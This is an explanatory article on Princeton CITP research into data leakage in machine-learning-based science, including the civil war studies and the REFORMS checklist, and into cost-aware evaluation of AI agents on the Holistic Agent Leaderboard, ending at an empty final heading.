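# Princeton CITP research on machine-learning reproducibility and AI agent evaluation

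## Checking a machine-learning study for data leakage

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are computer scientists who study when a reported performance number supports the claims based on it. They did this research with many co-authors at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), whose members work on digital technology and its effects on public life. The research grew out of Limits to Prediction, a graduate seminar that Narayanan taught with the sociologist Matthew Salganik in autumn 2020 and that Kapoor took as a student. The seminar critically examined the idea that bigger datasets and stronger algorithms make the future ever more predictable. Kapoor and Narayanan first studied scientific papers that use machine learning, and later studied AI agents.

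A machine-learning model learns from a set of examples called the training set. Researchers then measure its performance on a test set, which they kept out of training, because a model can do well on its training examples just by memorising them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grading rule, for comparing systems. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Its scaffold is the surrounding software that supplies the tools and instructions and manages the steps.

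*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) covers only ML-based science, meaning research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Scientists doing this research usually have access to the whole dataset, including the test data, while building the model, and there is often no later deployment that would expose a mistake. In contrast, the organisers of a prediction contest withhold the test set until the end, and a company can put a model into limited use and observe the results.

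A paper is computationally reproducible if someone else can run its code on its data and get the same results. Kapoor and Narayanan use a broader definition, calling a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the researchers analysed the data correctly. They explain on the project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, that code with a bug passes the narrow test because it returns the same wrong number every time. The broader definition is harder to apply because deciding whether an analysis is correct takes judgment. Failing to meet it does not prove a claim false, since the evidence may just fall short of the usual standard or support a narrower claim. Narayanan admits to several such failures in his own applied work and expects more.

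The Princeton researchers mostly look for data leakage, a spurious link between a model's inputs and the outcome created by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. New data will not contain the link, so leakage usually makes measured performance too high.

### Three arguments a study has to make

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage and group them under three arguments that authors owe their readers.

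Authors should first argue that nothing from the test set reached the model before the test. This can go wrong in four ways. There may be no test set. The researchers may preprocess the whole dataset before splitting it, for instance by filling in missing values or oversampling rare cases. They may use all the data to choose input variables. Or the dataset may contain duplicates that end up in both the training and test sets. Having no test set is a textbook error, but it is still common. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 100 neuropsychiatry studies that claimed to predict patient outcomes, 45 of which reported only how well the model fitted its own training data.

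Next, researchers have to argue that their input variables, or features, are legitimate. A feature is illegitimate if it stands in for the outcome or would not be available when someone makes a real prediction. One study predicted hypertension from health records that included the use of anti-hypertensive drugs. Taking these drugs reveals that a patient has already been diagnosed, and a new patient would not be on them. Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide this type of leakage further, because only someone who knows the field can judge which features are legitimate.

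The test data must also come from the population that the scientific claim is about, and the remaining three types of leakage violate this requirement. In temporal leakage, a model that should forecast the future trains on data later than its test cases. In non-independence, related samples end up in both the training and test data. In sampling bias, the test set leaves out part of the population, as when a study of autism diagnosis drops the borderline cases, which are the hardest. Non-independence can greatly inflate measured accuracy. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, a review from September 2025, describes an experiment by Yagis and colleagues on a single set of brain scans. Accuracy was 94% when they split the data by image slice, so that slices from one person could land on both sides, and 66% when they kept each person's slices together. The 66% figure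 is the relevant one because a doctor wants to diagnose new people.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has records on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have a disease. A model can score well by labeling every patient healthy, so researchers often oversample, which means repeating the rare cases until the classes balance. Here they repeat each sick patient's record until it fills 49 rows, which gives 980 sick rows and 980 healthy ones. They split the data only after this step, putting a random 80% of the 1,960 rows in the training set and the other 20% in the test set.

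On average, about 39 of a sick patient's 49 identical rows go to the training set and 10 to the test set. The patient's test rows have no copy in the training set only if all 49 rows land in the test set, which has a probability below 1 in 10^34. Suppose a model only stores the training rows, then labels a test row "sick" if it exactly matches a stored sick patient's row and "healthy" otherwise. It would get all 392 test rows right unless some healthy patient's record is identical to a sick patient's. On new patients, it would predict "healthy" every time and miss every case.

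Researchers can prevent this leak by splitting the data before copying any rows. If they keep the proportions the same, 16 sick patients go to training and 4 to the test. They can then copy each of the 16 until it has 49 rows, which matches the 784 healthy patients in the training set. The lookup model now finds none of the 4 sick patients in the test. It still scores 98% accuracy because 196 of the 200 test patients are healthy, so accuracy is a poor measure for rare outcomes. Four sick patients are also very few to test a model on, and copying their rows would not add new patients.

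A June 2023 paper claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy, which caused some excitement in the press. Princeton University's *predicting hits* explains that the study had data on 24 songs, with three features per song averaged over 33 listeners. Its authors oversampled these 24 rows into 10,000 synthetic ones before splitting the data into training and test sets. When the Princeton researchers split the data first, accuracy was little better than random.

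The same mistake appears in research on preterm birth. A public database holds electrical recordings of the uterus from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended early, and many studies reported near-perfect predictions from it. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) reviewed 24 machine-learning studies of these recordings and considered only three sound. Of the other 21, eleven appeared to have oversampled before splitting the data. Eight had tested on a subsample, and two had cut recordings into segments, which risks putting pieces of one recording in both the training and test sets. The 2023 text of REFORMS, which Vandewiele co-authored, overstates the oversampling problem by attributing it to all 21.

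### The civil war study

Most of the reviews that Kapoor and Narayanan collected only identify errors. In political science, Kapoor and Narayanan also corrected the errors and checked whether the conclusions still held. Several papers had reported that complex models, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. A systematic search found 124 papers, and they examined the 12 that predicted civil war, used a train-test split and shared complete code and data.

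They found errors in 4 of the 12, the only 4 that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. All had appeared in top-10 journals in political science and international relations. Muchlinski and colleagues had imputed missing values using the training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, had wrongly reused an imputed dataset. Kaufman and colleagues had used features that were proxies for the outcome.

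Papers in this literature usually measure performance by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case where war broke out than to a randomly chosen case where it did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. In Wang's paper, the complex model's AUC was 0.14 higher than that of logistic regression before correction and 0.01 higher after it. In the other three papers, the complex models had no advantage after correction.

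The study also found that nine of the 12 papers gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty when they compared models, a weakness unrelated to leakage. One of these papers had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data and reported an AUC of 0.85. Kapoor and Narayanan put the 95% confidence interval at 0.66 to 0.95, which is too wide to rank the model against the others.

*Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, 2018) defends one of the four papers, but it replies to Wang and to Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, and appeared years before the Princeton study. Muchlinski and colleagues conceded that two figures were wrong, and that a team member had posted the wrong code and data for an out-of-sample test and then lost part of the originals. They rebuilt the analysis, got similar results, and stood by their conclusion. They rightly pointed out that logistic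 regression can be right 98.4% of the time by never predicting a war. But for independent support they cited Wang's replication and Colaresi and Mahmood's paper, and Kapoor and Narayanan later found leakage in both. The letter therefore does not answer the later criticism, and it has lost its main corroboration. Muchlinski and colleagues do give a good argument for the broader sense of reproducibility, which is that an erroneous or even fraudulent paper can replicate perfectly.

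### How widespread, and how serious

Errors in four papers from one subfield could be due to chance, so Kapoor and Narayanan looked more widely, gathering reviews in which researchers had documented errors in their own fields. Their 2023 article lists 22 such reviews from 17 fields, which found errors in 294 papers. The web table of May 2024 lists 41 reviews from 30 fields, with errors in 648 papers. The total rose because more reviews were included, so the increase doesn't show whether the error rate changed. One review of attempts to predict court decisions accounts for 156 of the 648 papers.

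They call the total a lower bound for two reasons. Fields use different names for the same mistakes, so no search finds every review. Most reviewers also read only the papers, while many errors are in the code. None of the errors in the civil war studies was visible from the text.

However, the survey's count is a lower bound and can't be used to estimate how common leakage is. The survey includes papers because they report failures, so finding leakage in all of them is less surprising than it sounds. Researchers may also be more likely to review fields they already suspect. Counting sampling bias as leakage, which earlier writers did not do, adds little to the total because only one entry in the 2024 table, covering 3 papers, has sampling bias as its only fault.

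Kapoor and Narayanan call the failures a "crisis" because they are systemic and nobody has deployed a systemic solution. The table is fairly strong evidence that the failures are systemic in the fields it covers. Twenty of its entries give the number of papers reviewed, and in 11 of these more than half the papers had faults. Newer reviews suggest that the problem persists. In *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, from March 2026, 25 studies (62.5%) had selected features or imputed missing values on the whole dataset before splitting it.

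A count of affected papers also gives all leakage equal weight, which two 2026 benchmarks show can be misleading. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared clean and leaky versions of the same analysis on up to 2,047 datasets, and *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) made a similar comparison on eight. The table shows how much each error added to the AUC on average.

| Error | Roth | Sharma |
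|---|---|---|
| Rescaling features using all the data | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Copies of test rows in the training set | 0.004 to 0.024, depending on the model | 0.015 |
| Selecting features using all the data | 0.018, where features are many relative to rows | 0.019 |
| Replacing a category with its average outcome, test cases included | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Keeping whichever of ten models does best on the test set | 0.040 | not tested |

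Rescaling before the split, a standard textbook example of leakage, does next to nothing here. The errors that matter let test outcomes, or the test cases themselves, influence the model. (The last row somewhat overstates the harm, because Roth's baseline picks one of the models at random, and part of the gain comes from picking a better one.)

Leakage in published science can inflate scores by more than a couple of hundredths. Several of Sharma's datasets are so easy that clean models already score near 1, which leaves no room for inflation. Leakage also inflates scores more on small datasets. In Roth's tests, oversampling added 0.247 to the AUC at 50 rows and 0.069 at 2,000, though the paper is inconsistent about whether the copies crossed the split, so these figures may not measure exactly the mistake in the worked example. The effect also depends on how a step is done. Sharma found no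 gain from imputing with column medians, which contain no information about outcomes, but imputation that uses the outcome column can leak information about the answer into the test rows. An error with imputed data produced Wang's lead of 0.14, so "imputed before splitting" may describe a harmless mistake or one that invalidates the result.

Correcting for leakage does not always overturn a conclusion. *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates* (van de Mortel and van Wingen, 2025) re-examined a meta-analysis of studies predicting response to depression treatment. At least 20 of the brain-imaging studies (45%) showed signs of leakage. Excluding studies with suspected leakage lowered the log diagnostic odds ratio, a measure of how well a test separates two groups, from 2.53 to 2.02 for imaging and from 1.62 to 1.32 for clinical data. Imaging still performed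 better than clinical data, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

So "crisis" is a fair word for the fields where reviewers have found most papers affected, particularly where samples are small and the claim rests on a small improvement over a simpler method. The evidence doesn't establish a crisis in ML-based science as a whole. Establishing one would require rerunning the code for a random sample of papers and recording how many conclusions change, which the survey was not designed to do.

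### Info sheets and REFORMS

Kapoor and Narayanan's first remedy was the model info sheet, a form with 21 questions that guide authors through the three arguments. They tried it on the four faulty civil war papers and concluded that it would have exposed the leakage in each. This was an easy test because they already knew where the errors were. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, that a wrong answer may falsely reassure a reviewer, and that subtle leaks can go unnoticed when neither authors nor reviewers know much machine learning.

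REFORMS followed in 2023 and appeared in *Science Advances* in 2024. It is wider in scope, with 32 questions in eight modules: study goals, computational reproducibility, data quality, preprocessing, modelling, leakage, metrics and uncertainty, and generalizability. According to Princeton University's *REFORMS* page, nineteen researchers from computer science, data science, mathematics, social science and biomedicine agreed on it, most of them speakers or organisers at an earlier workshop on the subject. Each question comes with guidance on what counts as a sufficient answer. Authors can use it while they plan a study, referees can request a completed copy, and journals can require one. Kapoor and colleagues leave it to authors and referees to decide which items apply.

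Several items would reveal the error in the worked hospital example. Item 3e, on sample size, requires authors to report the number of individuals as well as the number of rows when one person can appear in several rows. A report of 980 rows labelled sick but only 20 sick patients would alert most referees. Item 4c requires a list of every transformation of the data, and under its guidance oversampling must happen separately within each fold, or portion, of the data. Item 6a requires a justification that preprocessing used only the training set, which an honest author could not give. Item 6b, on duplicates across the split, would also reveal the error.

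*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that someone who fabricated results could fill in REFORMS as easily as any other checklist. Honest mistakes also get through if an author wrongly believes that the data was split first and nobody runs the code. The post that announced the checklist, *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, acknowledges that a checklist is "far from enough".

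Nobody appears to have measured whether papers that use REFORMS contain less leakage. The nearest evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with code and data, and over 75% did in 2019, after the organisers introduced a checklist. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and it measures code sharing rather than whether the analysis was correct. Signs of uptake are modest. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), a reporting guideline for health economics, includes REFORMS among the guidelines it reviews, and van de Mortel and van Wingen recommend REFORMS for judging studies in meta-analyses.

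Roth (2026) is harsher, arguing in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* that checklists such as REFORMS did not stop leaked results from spreading into meta-analyses. Roth cites van de Mortel and van Wingen's letter, but it does not support this claim. The letter recommends REFORMS without testing it, and the meta-analysis it criticises dates from 2024, the year REFORMS came out in a journal, so few of the underlying studies could have used the checklist.

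Roth's alternative, software that blocks invalid analyses, is still worth considering. It will not train a model on data that has not gone through its own splitting step, and it allows one final assessment per test set in a session. Whether this reduces errors in practice is still untested. It would also miss the leak in the worked example if the hospital copied patient records before loading the data, because it does not check for changes users make by hand before the split.

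## Comparing AI agents on cost as well as accuracy

A comparison between two AI agents can mislead even when the test set is clean, because developers can often raise an agent's accuracy just by spending more on each task. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) therefore argued that evaluators should also measure each agent's cost and plot it against accuracy. They advised evaluators to decide whom the comparison is for and to hold back test material that matches how general the agent is claimed to be. The models they tested are long out of date, but researchers still use the method.

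### Measuring cost against simple baselines

Language models are partly random, so a second call can succeed where the first one failed. Suppose an agent solves a task 70% of the time, and a perfect checker stops it once it has the right answer. Three tries all fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so the agent succeeds 97.3% of the time. It needs a second try in 30% of cases and a third in 9%, which makes 1.39 runs on average. Accuracy has gone up by 27 points for 39% more money, and nobody has improved the agent. (This assumes that the tries are independent, so that failing once does not make failing again more likely.)

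Kapoor and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. Each problem has a few example tests, which an agent may use, and a separate set that decides the score. They reran three published agents that check their code against the example tests. When a test fails, LDB debugs the code, LATS searches through alternative versions, and Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again.

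They compared these agents with three baselines of their own. "Retry" calls the same model up to five times, stopping when the code passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the model's temperature setting, which makes the output more random. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. The table shows averages over five runs, and costs are for all 164 problems at April 2024 prices.

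| Agent | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 80.2% | $0.63 |
| GPT-4, called once | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |

LDB with GPT-4 in both roles cost 2.6 times as much as the warming baseline and scored 0.1 points higher, which is not a significant difference. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored lower. Earlier comparisons used baselines that were too weak to show this. The LDB paper reported an accuracy of 75.0% for GPT-4 alone, while Kapoor and colleagues measured 89.6%, so debugging had appeared to improve accuracy far more than it did.

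Retrying also raised accuracy much less than the arithmetic above implies. The retry baseline reached only 92.0%, whereas five independent tries at 89.6% would solve practically every problem. Some problems are too hard for the model however often it tries, and some wrong programs pass the example tests.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that accuracy alone cannot identify progress, since "scientifically meaningless methods such as retrying" also raise it. They left open whether planning and debugging help on harder tasks, and later evidence is mixed. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents given the same budget of thinking tokens (units of text that a model reads and writes). With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored 55.1% on one set of questions and a team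 working in sequence scored 50.7%. The team was ahead at 100 tokens, but *PACE* (2026) discounts comparisons at such small budgets because they cut the reasoning short. Tran and Kiela could match only the budgets they requested, because the provider's counts of tokens used were unreliable.

*EvoMAS* (2026), by contrast, provides evidence for complex designs. It describes a method for evolving teams of agents and tests it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Rerunning a single agent until it had used 29 million tokens left its score at 33.6%, the same as one run with 2.3 million. With a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the evolved teams stayed 7.7 points ahead at a matched budget. So the HumanEval result does not show that complex designs are useless in general, though a cost-controlled comparison was needed to show that this one was worth using.

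### The limit of retrying

Few checkers are perfect. Unit tests, for example, pass some programs that have bugs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), first titled "Inference Scaling fLaws", Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed that these errors limit the accuracy that retrying can achieve, whatever the budget.

Suppose each try is right with probability p, and the checker passes every right answer but also passes wrong ones at rate f. A try then ends the search with a right answer with probability p, and with a wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the agent tries again. With unlimited tries, the share of tasks it gets right is

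p / (p + (1 − p)f).

For p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, this is 0.3/0.37, or 81%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for a finite number of tries, which yields 61% for three tries and 80% for ten. With a perfect checker, ten tries would reach 97%.

These figures assume that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model solves half the tasks with probability 0.6 and can never solve the other half. The average is still 0.3, but unlimited retries now raise accuracy to only 47%, because every answer the checker accepts on an impossible task is wrong. Real benchmarks can be similarly uneven. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, the model would have a 96% chance of at least one right answer in ten tries. The average chance calculated from the solve rates for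 individual problems is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Stroebl and colleagues ran much larger sets of tests on programs that had passed the ordinary tests of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple coding problems. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Many weaker models could not match a single call to GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. On three coding benchmarks, Iyengar found that a wrong program is more likely to pass the tests if a stronger model wrote it. The two findings are compatible because stronger models write fewer wrong programs overall.

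Stroebl and colleagues also found that when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computation was free. Easy tasks are finished within a few tries, so later tries go mostly to hard tasks, where a wrong answer is more likely to be accepted.

They acknowledge that this weakens the case for resampling in *AI Agents That Matter*. It affects the case for retrying as a baseline less, because LDB, LATS and Reflexion also depend on imperfect tests. Evaluators should still include that baseline, but developers with a poor checker should not expect retrying to make a weak model perform like a strong one.

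### Plotting the Pareto frontier

One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on both cost and accuracy and better on one of them. The Pareto frontier consists of the agents that no other agent, or mix of agents, dominates. The group later built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public site that compares agents on many benchmarks. *About HAL* cites the 2024 paper to explain why the site reports costs by default. HAL's page on *Claude Code*, a scaffold from Anthropic, lists four runs with 2025 models on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents rerun the code behind 45 published papers. The accuracies come from automatic grading.

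| Model | Accuracy | Cost | On HAL's frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.78% | $87.16 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.22% | $68.33 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.67% | $65.58 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.22% | $331.79 | No |

The other three runs cost less than Opus 4.1 and solve more tasks, so they dominate it. Among those three, each more expensive run is also more accurate, so none dominates another. Yet HAL lists only Opus 4.5 on the frontier.

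The two Sonnet runs are excluded because a user can do better at the same cost by mixing other agents. If each task is sent at random to one of two agents, the expected cost and accuracy lie on the straight line between the two agents' results. The full *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard includes a run of DeepSeek V3.1 on a different scaffold, which scored 20.00% for $12.55. Sending about three-quarters of the tasks to Opus 4.5 and the rest to DeepSeek would cost $68.33, the same as Sonnet 4.5, with an expected accuracy of 63.2%. At Sonnet 4's cost of $65.58, a mix would be expected to score 61.1%. Both Sonnet runs are below the line, although no single run on the leaderboard dominates either of them.

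Sonnet 4.5 misses the line by one percentage point, which means very little because it is less than half a task and HAL ran each agent only once here. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) reanalysed HAL's data using a simpler frontier without mixing, and tested each step from one agent to the next more expensive one. They could not statistically distinguish the two agents' accuracy in 27 of 35 steps across seven benchmarks, and in 7 of 8 on CORE-Bench. With 45 tasks, distinguishing two agents takes a gap of at least six tasks, or 13.3 points, even with the most favourable pattern of results. A buyer should hesitate to pay more for an agent when the data don't show that it is more accurate, although it may be.

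The published costs can also be wrong. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed and cached, but the costs on the CORE-Bench leaderboard leave out this discount. For one run on a software benchmark, Srinivasan and Menzies reconstructed a cost of $41.76, compared with the published $489.29. They attribute the difference to how HAL accounted for cached text.

Despite these problems, the frontier is now a common way to report results. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for testing changes to coding agents, reports cost next to every score and cites the 2024 paper for the idea. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) does the same for 39 models that play games against each other. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest rating and costs about 28 cents a turn, while Gemini 4 Argon is second and costs about 7 cents. Claude Fable 5.2 is off the frontier because it rates just below Argon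 but costs more, at 13 cents.

### Optimising both at once

Developers can also design cheaper agents by considering cost and accuracy together. Kapoor and colleagues tried this on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles. They started from DSPy, a framework that improves an agent by adding up to eight worked examples to its prompt. The examples raise accuracy, but the developer pays for the extra tokens on every question. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ran an automatic search for settings that kept accuracy high and the prompt short, varying the number and choice of examples, the temperature and the formatting instructions.

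With GPT-3.5, the agent produced by the search found all the required articles for 50.9% of questions, at 17 cents per 100 questions. DSPy's two standard methods scored 49.5% and 47.0% at about 38 cents. With Llama-3-70B, the agent cost 41% less to run than DSPy and scored 60.1%, against roughly 62% for DSPy. The search cost $2.71 for GPT-3.5 and $3.84 for Llama-3-70B, which an operator would recover in savings over DSPy's simplest method after about 1,300 questions. The test used only 200 questions, and the error bars leave out the variation between searches, so this is more a demonstration than a measure of typical savings.

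### Deciding whom the comparison is for

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish model evaluation, which helps researchers learn which changes to a model's training or architecture improve it, from downstream evaluation, which helps buyers choose a system for a product. They think confusing the two has caused a lot of trouble.

Their example is NovelQA, which tests whether models can answer questions about whole novels. The benchmark gives the model a novel once and then asks all the questions together. On this test, GPT-4 scored 67.81% for $99.80 when it read the full text, and 67.89% for $52.80 when it saw only passages retrieved for each question. Retrieval looks about half as expensive. But readers usually ask one question at a time, and for a single question about a new novel Kapoor and colleagues calculated costs of $1.12 for the full text and 5 cents for retrieval, a ratio of about 22. NovelQA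 is a reasonable test of a model's ability to handle long texts, but a company building a chatbot for readers would draw the wrong conclusion about cost. (Discounts for cached text would now narrow the gap on follow-up questions.)

Dollar costs go out of date when prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3 model, for example, fell by 80% after its release. Kapoor and colleagues respond that buyers need current prices anyway, and that evaluators should publish token counts so that anyone can recalculate the costs. HAL's leaderboards let users enter new prices.

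Token counts cannot simply replace dollar costs, however, because models differ so much in price per token. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared the two measures in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, using eight benchmarks on which Claude Opus 4.1 was tested. The model was on the frontier for three benchmarks by token count and one by dollar cost. It cost $15 per million input tokens, against $1.25 for GPT-5. Dollar costs are more useful to buyers, while token counts are more useful to researchers studying how efficiently models work.

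Cost is also a poor measure of the limit of what a model can do. Someone who wants to know whether any agent can do a task at all should spend freely. The 2024 paper partly accepts this, granting that dollar costs do not suit model evaluation and that researchers may prefer to control for computation. But it requires some control for cost whenever a researcher credits a gain to a better design. This seems right, since extra tries could otherwise explain the gain.

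*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ranks 18 models on simulated business tasks, each run 20 times. GPT-5.6 Sol is the cheapest per successful attempt, and GPT-6 Astra is eighth. Astra rises to second and Sol falls to third when the models are ranked by cost per task solved in all 20 trials. A company might reasonably choose Sol if it checks every result, but prefer Astra if it cannot.

Most benchmarks also leave out the human user. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. Testing agents without human feedback can therefore underestimate how useful they would be to people who work with them.

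### Choosing a holdout set

A holdout set is test material that developers cannot see, so they cannot fit an agent to it. Agent benchmarks badly need one because they typically have only a few hundred tasks, and a developer can write knowledge of those tasks directly into the agent. A lookup table could score 100% on many of these benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the holdout should differ from what its developers have seen. They sorted 17 benchmarks into four levels of generality.

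| Level | Example of the claim | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | Solves US grade-school maths problems | Further problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | Books flights, even after a website changes | Cases that differ from the training cases | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Does any task on the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
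| Fully general | Works on the web and also controls robots | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

The counts are approximate, since the designers often did not state which level they intended and Kapoor and colleagues had to guess.

An agent can lead a benchmark by using procedures that would fail if a website changed. The WebArena benchmark has 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. In 2024 an agent called STeP led its leaderboard with an accuracy of 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. To open a Reddit user's profile, for example, the agent adds "/user/" and the name to the site's address. This stops working if the site changes its addresses, and an agent may rely on dozens of such procedures in one task. Even if each works 99% of the time, 30 in a row will all work only about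 74% of the time.

Kapoor and colleagues hold benchmark designers responsible for preventing shortcuts, because removing a shortcut from a benchmark is easier than inspecting every agent for it. They do not blame STeP's developers, who set out to build procedures for tasks they knew in advance. They expect STeP would do drastically worse on unfamiliar websites, which is plausible, but they did not test it. A good holdout for WebArena would need realistic changes to the sites as well as new tasks, and the designers would have to keep both secret. Another option is to test agents on real websites, as the designers of the shopping benchmark WebShop did with sites such as Amazon.

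While preparing the 2025 leaderboard paper, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that an agent scaffold in the official code for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had actual test tasks among the examples in its prompt. They had to throw out the results of runs they had already paid for.

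## Running many agents on many benchmarks: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The faulty TAU-bench scaffold was discovered because Kapoor and colleagues had recorded everything their agents did. They used HAL's harness, the software that runs agents on benchmarks and saves their results, costs and logs.

### One harness for every agent

Kapoor and colleagues built the harness because published results were hard to compare. They chose nine benchmarks, and on seven of them, no one had tested more than three of the study's models with the same scaffold. A difference between two published scores could therefore come from the model, the scaffold or both.

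To test an agent on HAL, a developer supplies one Python function that takes a task and returns an answer, then starts the evaluation with a single command. The harness spreads the tasks over hundreds of virtual machines, where the agent runs separately from the benchmark's software. It logs every call to the model, counts the tokens and calculates their cost in dollars by default. It then grades the answers and updates the leaderboard. An evaluation that could take weeks when the tasks ran one after another now takes hours.

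The harness removes many errors that nobody would notice from the final score alone. Some scaffolds crash silently, so the model gets a zero for a software fault. Others work only with one company's models. OpenAI broke several scaffolds when it removed a setting from o3 and o4-mini. The library HAL uses to call different models did not support GPT-5's reasoning at first. Kapoor and colleagues fixed such problems once for all the benchmarks. They could not fix everything, because some providers change the model behind a name without notice.

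HAL encrypts its published logs to keep automated scrapers from collecting the benchmark tasks. Anyone can download the decryption script, so the encryption does not stop a developer who wants to see the tasks.

### The 2025 study

Kapoor and colleagues published their results in October 2025, and ICLR, a machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026. They ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. This took 21,730 rollouts (single attempts by one agent at one task) and cost about $40,000.

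The researchers varied the scaffold as well as the model to see how the two interact. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, so a leaderboard that used only one of these scaffolds would have favoured one company's models. The researchers also built a general-purpose scaffold and compared it with specialised ones. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, though the general-purpose one was usually cheaper.

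The most widely noticed result concerns reasoning effort, or how much a model thinks before it acts. Kapoor and colleagues compared a lower and a higher setting for four models, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that more reasoning reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties.

This is weak evidence that more reasoning worsens results. If the reasoning setting made no difference, at least 21 of the 36 comparisons would still go against more reasoning about one time in five, even with no ties. Several benchmarks have only 45 or 50 tasks, so one or two tasks can decide a comparison. The "high" setting for Anthropic's models was only 4,096 tokens, so the study provides little evidence about much longer reasoning. It does show that paying for more reasoning did not reliably improve results with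 these 2025 models.

By November 2026, Princeton University's *HAL* site had grown to 26,597 rollouts. The additions include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but the team has since paused adding new models to work on reliability. The table shows the best automatically graded score on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best score | Model and release date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 38.8% | o3, April 2025 | $15.15 |
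| CORE-Bench Hard (rerunning papers' code) | 77.8% | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | $87.16 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 74.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | $178.20 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 42.3% | GPT-5, August 2025 | $171.07 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software issues) | 72.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | $463.90 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 9.2% | o3, April 2025 | $111.11 |
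| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 33.3% | o3, April 2025 | $11.69 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 56.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | $42.11 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 69.1% | GPT-5, August 2025 | $116.63 |

All of these models date from 2025, so the table is not a guide to what agents can do now. o4-mini tied two of the best scores at a lower cost, reaching 9.2% on SciCode for $1.74 and 56.0% on TAU-bench for $11.36.

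### Reading the logs

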